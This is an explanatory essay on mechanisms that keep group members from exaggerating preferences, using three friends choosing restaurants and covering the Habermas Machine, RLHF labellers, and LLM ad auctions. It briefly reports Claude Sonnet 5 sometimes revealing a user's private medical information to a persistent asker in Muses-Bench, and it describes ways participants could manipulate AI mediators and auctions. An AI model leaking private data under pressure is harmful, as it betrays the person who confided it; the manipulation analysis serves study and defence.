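A median is strategy-proof for a single question, but separate medians for two questions can reward a false answer when someone's preference on one depends on the result of the other. Suppose the friends take separate medians for price and distance, and the median price is €30. Chloe would travel 10 km for a €60 dinner but only 2 km for a €30 one. Ana wants 2 km and Ben wants 10 km. If Chloe gives her honest ideal of €60 and 10 km, the group travels 10 km for a €30 dinner. If she says 2 km instead, the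 group travels only 2 km and pays the same price.

### A strong dislike that doesn't count

The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far someone's wish is from the middle. That is also its main fault, as the beauty farm (a spa for beauty treatments) in Jameson's travel planner showed. If two people mildly want a beauty farm and the third hates the idea, the median is the same as if the third were only slightly against it. Any rule that lets a sincere strong dislike pull the result away from the middle also lets people do so by faking one.

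Jameson also tried automated mechanism design, a method developed by Conitzer and Sandholm. A computer searches for the non-manipulable rule that does best on average at a chosen goal, such as total satisfaction or a mixture of satisfaction and equality. The search takes into account how likely different preferences are in the setting, so the resulting rule can suit the group better than the median does.

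But the rules it produced tended to treat members differently and to involve chance, and they sometimes gave a rating higher or lower than anyone in the group had asked for. Jameson found that the designers could prevent much of this by adding constraints to the search. Even then, people found the rules harder to understand, remember and apply than a simple one like the median.

He concludes that a designer should consider all the alternatives, including familiar rules that people can manipulate, such as the average. That seems sensible for friends. A language model might explain an automatically designed rule well, but Ana would still have to trust a procedure she couldn't check in her head.

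### What random dictatorship costs the friends

Restaurants can rarely be ordered along a single scale, so the median often can't be used, but random dictatorship can. The model only has to identify each person's favourite. The program then draws one of the three members at random and picks that member's favourite, so what members write about the other restaurants has no effect on the choice.

For the three friends, each restaurant would win a third of the time. The expected total is (17 + 21 + 14) / 3, about 17.3, compared with 21 for pizza. If Ana exaggerates successfully under the highest-total rule, the group gets Thai, with a total of 17. Ruling out her lie in this way therefore lowers the group's expected total by almost as much as the lie would.

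The highest-total rule would be the better choice unless Ana's lie succeeded on more than about 92% of evenings. The comparison is less favourable to the rule if members respond with false vetoes, which could leave the group with sushi and a total of 14. The comparison also counts only the total, and some groups would accept a lower total in exchange for a draw that gives each member an equal chance and leaves nothing to argue about.

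### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system that combines a language model with a voting rule is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. It helps people who disagree on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, agree on a joint statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of the system's makers, explains how it works.

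Each participant writes a short opinion with reasons. One language model uses these opinions to write many candidate statements, for example 32. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. The system then combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and resolves cycles by the strength of the majorities.

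In the 2024 study, participants ranked statements themselves and then wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised winner. Each question took about 15 minutes.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most. Like the three friends, the groups were small, with at most five members, and everyone had equal standing. However, they were agreeing on a text about public policy, and the result had no immediate effect on their own lives.

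Tessler and colleagues give a reason for using rankings instead of numerical predictions of how much each person would agree with a statement. An earlier version of their system combined such predictions, which assumed that one person's strength of feeling could be compared directly with another's. They note that this may have made the system easier to influence by dramatic overstatement.

Rankings probably help, but the model has to infer them from text. If Ana writes that she can't stand pizza, the second model may rank pizza below sushi as well as below Thai, so exaggerating how strongly she feels would change the predicted order. For the three friends, that order creates the same cycle as before, and the Schulze method also leaves a three-way tie.

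### Where a participant could mislead the machine

A participant's opinion is used twice, to write the candidate statements and to predict how that person would rank them. An exaggerated opinion could therefore add a more extreme statement to the election and also win it a vote. With a fixed list of restaurants, Ana could use exaggeration to win a vote for a restaurant but not to add one to the list.

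Participants could also rank the statements dishonestly. The Schulze method isn't strategy-proof with three or more candidates, so a false ranking can sometimes help. The final choice is a majority vote between two statements, which gives nobody a reason to lie, but the earlier rounds have already determined which two remain.

Participants could also exaggerate in their criticisms. The machine represented majority and minority opinions in proportion after the first round but gave minorities extra weight after the second. A participant who is fairly happy with a draft might therefore do better by writing as if they disagreed with it and had been ignored. This is a guess about incentives, and testing it would require an experiment in which participants had something to gain.

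Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's design assumes sincere input. They warn that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. They call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system. They also suggest looking for ways to detect insincere opinions, reward honest ones, or allow for strategic behaviour when combining the rankings.

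Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) reach a similar verdict in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They apply a checklist for democratic procedures to the machine and describe its robustness as "not fully tested". They think the rounds of criticism may offer some protection, because participants can challenge a skewed statement, but that an extreme opinion might influence the model more than a moderate one. They also see few safeguards against several people submitting slanted opinions together. Michiel Bakker worked on both the machine and the checklist paper, so the assessment isn't fully independent. It is also based on reasoning about the machine's design, not on attempts to manipulate the machine.

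### Summaries that reward extreme proposals

An assistant may influence a group before any vote by summarising what its members want. Behrens and colleagues show how a summary can reward somebody for taking an extreme position. In their example, 27 people state their preferred room temperature, with one person at each whole degree from 11 to 19°C, 21 to 29°C and 31 to 39°C. The system represents them all with the three temperatures that minimise the sum of the squared distances from each person's preference to the nearest of the three.

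If everyone is honest, the system shows 15, 25 and 35°C. The next table shows what happens when the person who wants 32°C reports something else.

| Report | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32°C (honest) | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 54°C | 15 | 25.6 | 38.25 |
| 55°C | 17.86 | 32.75 | 55 |
| 55°C, distances not squared | 15 | 25 | 36 |

A liar who asks for 55°C is so far from everyone else that the system assigns one of the three temperatures to that person alone. The other 26 people share the remaining two, and the middle temperature rises from 25 to 32.75°C, very near what the liar actually wanted. Anyone who treats the middle temperature as a compromise would lean towards 32.75°C.

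To make the trick work, the liar would have to know roughly what the others had said, because a report of 54°C has little effect. The summary would also have to influence people, which Behrens and colleagues present as a hypothesis but didn't test. Using plain distances instead of squared ones nearly removes the effect in this example. Showing that 14, 12 and 1 people support the three temperatures might also help.

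Behrens and colleagues suspect that human moderators and language models could make the same mistake without calculating anything, because both may try to mention something fairly close to every view. An assistant that shortlists three restaurants "to cover everyone's tastes" might choose one to suit the member with the most extreme demand. Even if the vote that follows is fair, that member could still benefit from having made the demand.

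### Learning from several people's feedback

Members can also misreport when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward function, which scores answers in line with those judgments, and trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. A shared assistant could learn from its members' reactions over several months in a similar way.

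*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who want to influence the trained model. Each labeller values an outcome as a weighted sum of its features. A strategic labeller compares outcomes using weights other than their own.

One of their examples can be restated in terms of restaurants. Suppose Ana cares only about quiet and Ben only about price. Restaurant A scores ½ for quiet and ½ for price, while restaurant B scores ¾ for quiet and 0 for price. If both people are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so a method that maximises the total learns to choose A. If Ana pretends to dislike low prices as much as she likes quiet, A's apparent total falls to ½ and the method chooses B. Ana's true value then rises from ½ to ¾, while Ben's falls from ½ to 0.

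A single liar can do much more harm than this. In another example, the honest labellers all want the same thing, but each states only a mild preference. The liar claims the strongest permitted preference for a feature that nobody cares about, because the only outcome with that feature also contains a tiny amount of something the liar wants. With six labellers, the five honest ones might each use a fifth of the permitted strength, and the liar's claim would just outweigh all five. The honest labellers would then lose almost everything for a tiny gain to the liar.

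Preventing exaggeration completely can greatly reduce the group's total rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a strategy-proof method with k labellers achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose each of three friends rates a different restaurant 10, and all of them rate a fourth one 9 and everything else 0. The fourth restaurant has a total of 27, but random dictatorship never picks it and always produces a total of 10, or 37% of the best. If the 9s moved closer to 10, the share would approach a third. The loss is much smaller in the original example, where random dictatorship achieves 17.3 of 21, or 83%.

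### A median for trained models

To avoid this drawback, Kleine Buening and colleagues make an extra assumption and use a median. Their method uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate that person's weights and a range of uncertainty around them. For each feature, it takes the median of the labellers' weights. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data.

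Assuming the model can adjust every feature independently, the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature if the model knew the labellers' weights exactly. The vote would be on whether to have as much or as little of the feature as possible. A labeller in the majority would have nothing to gain from lying, and one in the minority couldn't change the result by claiming to feel more strongly, so telling the truth would be the best strategy.

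Because the method estimates the weights, truth-telling is only approximately best. The most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each person makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible outcomes poorly. Four times as many comparisons would halve this maximum gain, other things being equal. The reading stage of a shared assistant has the same weakness, because errors in estimating what people want can create a reason to misreport even when the rule would not.

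These results are mathematical, and they suit large groups better than small ones. The limit on the total value the method can lose includes a term proportional to √(d/k), which shrinks only as the number of labellers, k, grows. Three friends can't reduce it by giving more feedback. They also can't adjust the features of a restaurant independently, because the garden comes with the Thai place and the low price with the pizzeria. The method is better suited to settings such as the length or formality of an assistant's answers.

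### Limiting manipulation instead of preventing it

The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each option a probability. Its more modest goal is to limit how far a group of people with the same favourite can raise that favourite's probability by lying. The method needs only pairwise comparisons. For each option, it finds the rival that does best against it and records the share of people who prefer the option to that rival. It then sets each option's probability in proportion to this share.

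Two of the three friends prefer pizza to Thai, and two prefer it to sushi, so pizza's share is 2/3 and the shares of Thai and sushi are 1/3 each. The probabilities are therefore 50% for pizza and 25% each for Thai and sushi. The expected total is 18.25, higher than under random dictatorship but below pizza's total of 21.

If Ana falsely ranks pizza last, all three shares become 1/3, and so do the probabilities. Thai becomes more likely, but so does sushi, and her expected utility falls from 5.5 to 5.3. The lie would help her if she valued pizza at less than 5, so the method isn't strategy-proof, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their guarantee limits how over-represented a group can become, but it doesn't remove an individual's reason to misreport.

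Under the guarantee, a group can't push the probability of its favourite above the midpoint between its share of the population and 1. For one friend out of three, that is (1/3 + 1) / 2, or two thirds. This limit is weak for a small group, but a tighter version, which takes the other members' comparisons into account, gives a limit of exactly one third for Thai, and Ana's lie reaches it. Under the highest-total rule, one false rating raised Thai's probability from 0 to 1.

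Kim and colleagues also tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When people who shared a favourite misreported together, they raised its probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under standard training from feedback, which in theory behaves like the Borda rule. Under a version of the new method that leaned slightly towards majority favourites, they raised it by only 0.09 points.

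The protection made the recommendations less popular. People preferred the standard method's choice to a random film in 78% of comparisons, but preferred the choice of the new method's most proportional version in only 60%. Similarly, the friends would have less to fear from Ana's lies, but they would eat sushi one Friday in four, even though it has the lowest total of the three.

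## Making strong claims costly or checkable

Random dictatorship and the median stop exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, but this leads to worse group choices. A group could instead let strong wishes count but make members give something up to express them, such as money or a strong claim they might need next month. It could also ask for evidence of facts such as an allergy or an appointment.

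### Budgets for strong claims

Ana can call pizza unbearable every Friday because she loses nothing by saying so. A group that makes many similar decisions could give each member a budget that lets them claim a strong preference only about as often as people really have one. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) that such budgets can make honesty worthwhile.

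In their simplest example, two people repeatedly choose between two options. Each person is equally likely to favour either option, and equally likely to feel strongly (worth 2) or mildly (worth 1) about it. If they had only one decision to make, both would claim to feel strongly, so the best they could do would be to vote and toss a coin when they disagreed. They disagree with unequal strength in a quarter of cases, and in half of those, or one decision in eight, the person who cares less wins the toss.

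If two people face two decisions, each can declare exactly one important. This shows which decision each cares about more, and neither has a reason to lie. In a longer series, each person must report each of the four possible preferences on a quarter of the decisions, and a program picks the option with the higher reported total. Anyone who swaps a strong and a mild preference wins more often on the decision they care less about, so the lie doesn't help them unless they expect the other person to report differently on the two decisions.

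The general theorem covers any finite set of options and, with some extra rules, larger groups. It applies to any target rule for which no alternative would make one person better off on average without making someone else worse off. As the number of decisions grows, the share of false reports shrinks towards zero and the outcomes approach those the target rule would produce if everyone were honest. Jackson and Sonnenschein also show that people who coordinate their lies gain almost nothing in the long run. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper, but the theorem still holds.

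When each person has a fixed budget to divide among their claims, giving more weight to one leaves less for the others, so nobody has to compare Ana's misery with Ben's. A friend who writes in superlatives about everything gets no more influence than one who writes "fine".

The theorem assumes that preferences are independent across people and decisions, and that the designer knows how often each preference occurs, which a household would have to guess. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) measures how sensitive such budgets are to a wrong guess. It also proves a limit on the errors when the number of decisions is finite, and no mechanism without payments can improve on that limit.

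A budget of strong claims forces even honest people to misreport when there are few decisions. Someone who feels strongly about half of their decisions on average will feel strongly about exactly six out of twelve only 23% of the time. With a budget of six strong claims, they would have to misstate how strongly they feel about 1.4 of the twelve decisions on average, or 11%. Over 100 decisions, the share falls to 4%, but friends who eat out once a month would need more than eight years to make that many.

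### Storable votes and quadratic voting

In *Storable Votes*, Casella (2002) proposed a simpler budget, which inspired Jackson and Sonnenschein's work. Members of a committee that meets regularly can save votes from one meeting for a later one. They can then cast several votes on a proposal they care about and none on one they don't, and nobody has to know in advance how often strong preferences occur.

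Casella (2005) proved that two voters do better with this than with ordinary voting. That isn't always true with more voters, but her analysis suggests that the gains persist if the group is large enough, opinions aren't too polarised or the series of decisions is long enough. Three friends may be too few, so they would do better to use the scheme for a long series of decisions.

The best number of votes to cast is hard to calculate, but participants in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) did almost as well as the theory predicted without finding the optimal strategy. They did so by casting more votes when they cared more. According to Casella (2011), even a single bonus vote on top of the regular ones can improve on majority voting when the list of proposals is fixed.

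Quadratic voting lets people buy votes with a budget of credits at a rising price. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and four cost 16. If a voter believes that each extra vote raises the chance of winning by the same small amount, they will keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. The cost of the next vote rises roughly in proportion to the number bought, so someone who cares three times as much buys about three times as many.

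This reasoning suits a large electorate better than a group chat. If Ana wants Thai and can see that pizza is three votes ahead, she needs four votes to win, however much she cares. She will buy either four or none, so her purchase shows little about how strongly she wants Thai. Allies can also buy the same number of votes for fewer credits. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but two people who buy five each pay 50 in total.

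### One strong claim a month

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a flat and have four yes-or-no questions to settle this month. The table shows how much each of them would gain or lose if the answer were yes.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a party | 6 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Hire a cleaner | −1 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| Get a cat | 2 | 2 | −8 | −4 |
| Subscribe to a film service | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

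Under majority rule, Ana, Ben and Chloe get the cat and the film service but no party and no cleaner, for a combined total of −2. Now suppose each has one strong claim a month, which counts as three votes instead of one. Ana uses hers for the party, Ben for the cleaner and Chloe against the cat. Each wins by three votes to two, and the combined total rises to 8. All three are better off, with Ana's total rising from 3 to 6, Ben's from 4 to 7 and Chloe's from −9 to −5.

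Nobody can gain by using their strong claim on a different question. If Ben used his for the cat, he would win that vote and gain 2, but he would lose the cleaner, which is worth 7 to him. If strong claims were unlimited, everyone would use them on every question, and the results would be the same as under majority rule.

The example makes the scheme look better than it is, because each flatmate happens to have exactly one strong wish. Someone with two in the same month would have to give one up, and someone with none could use their claim on something trivial. Letting people save claims would help with both problems.

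A language model can still read the wishes in this scheme, but a program should treat a wish as strong only if the member uses a claim on it. When Ana writes that she can't face another quiet weekend, the assistant could ask whether she wants to use a claim. If she says no, her wish counts as one vote, however moving her message was. The assistant could also show everyone how many claims each person has left, to further deter exaggeration.

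Vetoes could work the same way. If Ana has one veto a month, she can use it to replace pizza with Thai and gain 4 points. But if the group might choose sushi over pizza on a later Friday, when the veto would be worth 6 points to her, she has a reason to save it. On the last Friday of the month, she would have no reason to save it unless she could carry it over. In the Northbrook gym, a limit of five vetoes would have forced the members who rejected nearly every station to decide which stations they hated most.

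The members also have to agree on what counts as one decision. If Ana can divide the party into separate questions about guests, music and finishing time, an opponent may need three claims to stop her. In a 2011 paper, Casella studied storable votes with an agenda that isn't fixed in advance, because control over the agenda may matter especially when people can concentrate their votes.

A veto budget doesn't suit real allergies, because someone who can't eat dairy may need to rule out a restaurant every week. But if allergies are exempt from the limit, a member who has run out of vetoes has a reason to invent an allergy.

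### Fixing how often each option wins

A limit on strong claims does not restrain advocacy, because a member can argue well without claiming that anything matters a lot. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a decision-maker who relies on information from a persuader with their own aims. A quota rule fixes the overall probability of each outcome, whatever information the persuader provides, but the decision-maker can still use that information to choose when each outcome happens. The paper proves that such rules are optimal when the decision-maker knows neither the persuader's aims nor what information the persuader can supply.

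Two friends with different favourites could each have a quota of six dinners out of twelve. The better writer couldn't get more than six, but might still get the better evenings by writing more persuasively.

The paper's proof is for one persuader and one decision-maker, so it doesn't cover three friends who argue with each other. The friends would also have to agree on the quota, and the best writer could have the most influence on that discussion.

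### Paying for the loss to others

Ball and Kattwinkel note in an earlier version of their paper, *Linking Mechanisms* (2023), that with enough decisions, quotas can achieve the same results as separate mechanisms that use payments. For a single dinner, however, there is nothing to budget, so any price has to be in money.

Under the Clarke payment, the group picks the option with the highest reported total, and each member pays for the loss that their participation causes the others. Suppose one point is worth €1 to each of the three friends. If they are honest, pizza wins with 21 points. Without Ben, Ana and Chloe would choose Thai, which gives them 15 points to pizza's 14, so Ben pays €1. If Ana or Chloe were absent instead, the other two would still choose pizza, so Ana and Chloe pay nothing.

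Ana can still get Thai by claiming to hate pizza. Ben and Chloe then get 7 between them instead of 15, so she pays the €8 difference.

| | Choice | Ana's utility | Ana's payment | What she has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | Pizza | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ana rates pizza 0 | Thai | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Ana can't gain by lying, whatever the numbers are. After the payment, she is left with her own utility plus the others' reported total, minus what the others would have had without her. She can't change the amount subtracted, which is 15 here. She is left with 17 − 15 = 2 if the group chooses Thai, 21 − 15 = 6 if it chooses pizza and 14 − 15 = −1 if it chooses sushi. She therefore wants the same option as the group, the one with the highest total, and honest ratings are the surest way to get it.

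Inventing a dairy allergy doesn't help Ana either. She pays the same €8, as long as the calculation of what Ben and Chloe would choose without her still includes pizza as an option. But a member who really can't eat dairy also pays €8, and few friends would accept a rule that charges someone for an allergy.

Payments also measure strength of feeling by willingness to pay. If Chloe earns far more than the others, €8 may mean little to her, so she can outbid them even when they care more. Many friends would also dislike being billed for their preferences. A household could charge points instead of euros, but members will avoid wasting points only if they can spend them later, which makes the scheme another budget over repeated decisions.

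The group can't share the payments among its members, because that gives them a new reason to lie. Suppose Ana and Chloe split Ben's €1. If Ana rates pizza 3 instead of 6, pizza still beats Thai 18 to 17, but Ben now pays €4 and Ana's share rises from 50 cents to €2. To keep everyone honest, the money has to leave the group. It could go to a charity, as long as the members don't care which one. If it went to the company that runs the assistant, the company would profit from disagreements.

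Two members can also cheat together. If Ana and Chloe both report 10 for Thai and 0 for everything else, Thai wins with 22 points. Thai would still win if either one's report were removed, so neither pays. Ana gains 4 points and Chloe loses 3, so both would be better off if Ana bought Chloe a dessert worth €3.50. Ben gets the restaurant he likes least. Friends who can message each other privately could easily make such a deal.

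### Auctions for a model's words

The Clarke payment requires a program that finds the option with the highest total. This is easy when the options are three restaurants but impossible when they are every text a model could write, such as all possible holiday plans. If the program picks a good option that isn't the best, honesty may no longer be the best strategy. Researchers have designed auctions that handle text differently, though for advertisers rather than friends.

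*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction for advertisers who share a piece of text. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Each advertiser submits a bid and supplies a model that writes the kind of advertisement it wants. The auction can average the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids, and draw the next token from the result. An advertiser pays only if its bid changed the token, and it pays the smallest bid that would have done so.

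Dütting and colleagues tried this with a modified version of Google's Bard model, combining advertisements for an invented airline and an invented hotel. As the airline's share of the bids fell, the text went from advertising only the airline to advertising both, and then only the hotel.

Dütting and colleagues require auctions to have two properties. An advertiser must pay more exactly when the probabilities move closer to its wishes, and the others' bids must never change which of its own two possible bids serves it better. They prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent to one in which a higher bid never moves the probabilities away from the bidder's wishes. Under a further assumption about what advertisers prefer, every auction of this kind has a payment rule like the one above. Averaging the probabilities qualifies, but a related method that averages their logarithms doesn't,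 because it can make a token more likely than any advertiser wanted.

They assume that the organiser knows the advertisers' models, because they think it implausible that an advertiser could usefully misreport one. They don't prove that advertisers will submit honest models. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that the auction is easy to manipulate without this assumption.

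A small calculation supports them. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one advertiser's model gives the brand name a 60% chance of coming next. A rival bids €1, and its model gives the brand name a 20% chance. To raise the combined chance to 50% with its true model, the advertiser must bid €3 and pays 25 cents on average. If it instead submits a model that always writes the brand name, it can reach 50% with a bid of 60 cents and an average payment of about 8 cents. Students exaggerated in the same way in the averaging experiment.

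Soumalias and colleagues designed an auction that removes this incentive. A model writes several complete replies, and each advertiser reports how much each reply is worth to it. A program adds up the reports and picks a reply at random, giving better odds to those with higher totals. The program also favours replies that a neutral model would be likely to write, so that the advertisers don't ruin the answer for the user.

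In the restaurant example, the three replies could be "Thai", "pizza" and "sushi", all equally likely under the neutral model. The results below assume that the program gives the reports the same weight as Soumalias and colleagues did in their experiments.

| | Chance of Thai | Chance of pizza | Ana's average utility | Her payment | What she has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | 2% | 98% | 6.1 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
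| Ana rates pizza 0 | 84% | 11% | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.5 |

As under the Clarke payment, the lie usually gets Ana Thai but costs her more than it is worth. Soumalias and colleagues prove that each advertiser does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, even if the model has written only a few replies. They also prove that the draw approaches the best possible balance between advertisers and user as the number of replies grows.

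They tested the auction with Llama 2 on 50 questions, repeating each 25 times with different random draws. With 20 replies, the results almost matched their estimate of the ideal balance, as long as the model writing the replies had descriptions of the advertisers. The tests measured reply quality and revenue, while the claim about honesty is based on the proof.

Soumalias and colleagues say their auction could serve any group that can charge its members money. Three friends could use it to plan a holiday. An assistant would draft twenty itineraries, and each friend's AI agent would score them. But the auction has the same drawbacks as other payments among friends, and it can't guarantee that taking part won't leave someone worse off. If an advertiser stays out, the reply may be unfavourable to it, and a friend who stays out still has to go on the holiday the others choose.

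### Comparing a report with other reports

A group could reward members for telling the truth instead of charging them for influence. *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes paying people for written reports that a language model finds consistent with what others wrote. If the truth becomes known later, the payment can depend on how well the model predicted it from the reports.

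One of Della Penna's examples has six people and two hidden facts, each either 0 or 1. Three people have a clue about one fact, the other three have a clue about the other, and each clue is right two times out of three. The question is whether the two facts differ. Nobody with a single clue can do better than guessing, so a betting market on the answer would attract no trades. A model that reads all six reports can take the majority view on each fact and combine them. With these numbers, this gives the right answer only about 62% of the time, although Della Penna says it does so with high probability.

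He proves that honesty is an equilibrium if the model is good enough and can detect a false report by comparing it with the others' true ones. People must also care only about their payment and not about the decision. Ana doesn't meet the last condition, because she cares where she eats. The model also couldn't detect a false report about her taste, because nothing in Ben's and Chloe's honest messages shows how much she likes pizza.

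Della Penna suggests that his conditions hold when a city asks future residents how they would like to live, because many of them will have similar needs. But the city can't tell whether a particular resident is exaggerating just by knowing that other people want a quiet street. A payment for consistency could also reward people who agree on a false story.

The approach works better for claims about the world. Ben and Chloe know whether they had pizza last time, so the assistant can ask them. Friends also know something about each other's tastes, and Chloe may remember Ana finishing a whole pizza in May. However, Chloe wants pizza herself, so her testimony isn't neutral.

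### Charging for what turns out to be false

Some of Ana's arguments mix wishes with information that matters to everyone. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) study people who have private knowledge of both their own wishes and such information. They prove that no mechanism based only on what people report can always reach the best outcome in such cases. They propose calculating the payments later, using data that shows how things turned out. For advertising, the data could be how often people clicked on a link.

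Suppose Ana says that the Thai place has a garden and is very quiet. Chloe then raises her rating for Thai from 5 to 8 and Ben raises his from 2 to 4, so Thai beats pizza by 22 to 21. Under the ordinary Clarke payment, Ana pays €3, the difference between the 15 that Ben and Chloe would have got from pizza and the 12 they expect from Thai. That leaves her with 7, more than the 6 she would have got from pizza.

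If there is no garden and the place is noisy, Ben and Chloe actually get 7 between them. A payment calculated in advance would still be €3, so Ana would profit from making up her claim. If the assistant waits until after dinner and calculates the payment from the facts, she pays €8 and is left with 2. If her claim was true, she pays only €3, so she loses nothing by sharing useful information.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium if the data fully reveals the relevant facts, and approximately an equilibrium if the data becomes accurate enough. A garden is easy to check for, and noise is fairly easy to measure. The method doesn't help with Ana's dislike of pizza, because dinner at the Thai place produces no data about it.

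### Asking for proof

Requiring evidence makes exaggeration harder because an honest member can provide it, while a liar can't or can do so only with difficulty. A doctor's letter could confirm an allergy, and a train ticket could confirm that someone has to leave at nine. If the assistant accepted "I'm allergic to dairy" as a proven constraint only with the letter attached, Ana could no longer send the most effective false message.

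Dismissing a real allergy is dangerous, so the group could respect an allergy claim immediately and ask for proof only if the member makes it repeatedly. A false claim would then work for only an evening or two.

Checking only some claims takes less work and is less intrusive. Ana gains 4 points if nobody checks her false allergy. Suppose that when a check catches her, the group goes for pizza, as it would have if she had not lied, and she loses the right to make strong claims, which is worth 12 points to her. She then gains nothing on average if the assistant checks a quarter of such claims. But if one in five honest members has no document, punishing missing proof at this rate of checking would wrongly penalize 5% of honest claims. Penalties should therefore apply only when a claim proves false, not whenever proof is missing. A liar can take advantage of this by saying she never saw a doctor.

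Calendars are weaker evidence than they seem. An assistant with access to Ana's calendar can see that she is marked as busy at seven, but she could have added the entry a minute earlier. An appointment is harder to fake if another person has accepted it or if it was there before the group began planning. The assistant needs to know only when she is free, not whom she is meeting.

A medical document reveals far more. If Ana sends it to the assistant privately, Ben and Chloe don't see it, but the company that runs the assistant may store it. The assistant could also disclose its contents to someone who keeps asking, as Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did in Muses-Bench. A clinic could reduce this risk by signing a short digital statement that Ana must avoid dairy, without giving a diagnosis. The assistant would then tell the group only that the constraint is confirmed.

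Some reasons have no documents to prove them. A member may avoid a restaurant because a former partner works there, or avoid alcohol for reasons they have never told anyone. A rule that honours only proven constraints would force them to either reveal the reason or accept a plan they object to. Giving each member a small number of vetoes that need no explanation would spare them that choice.
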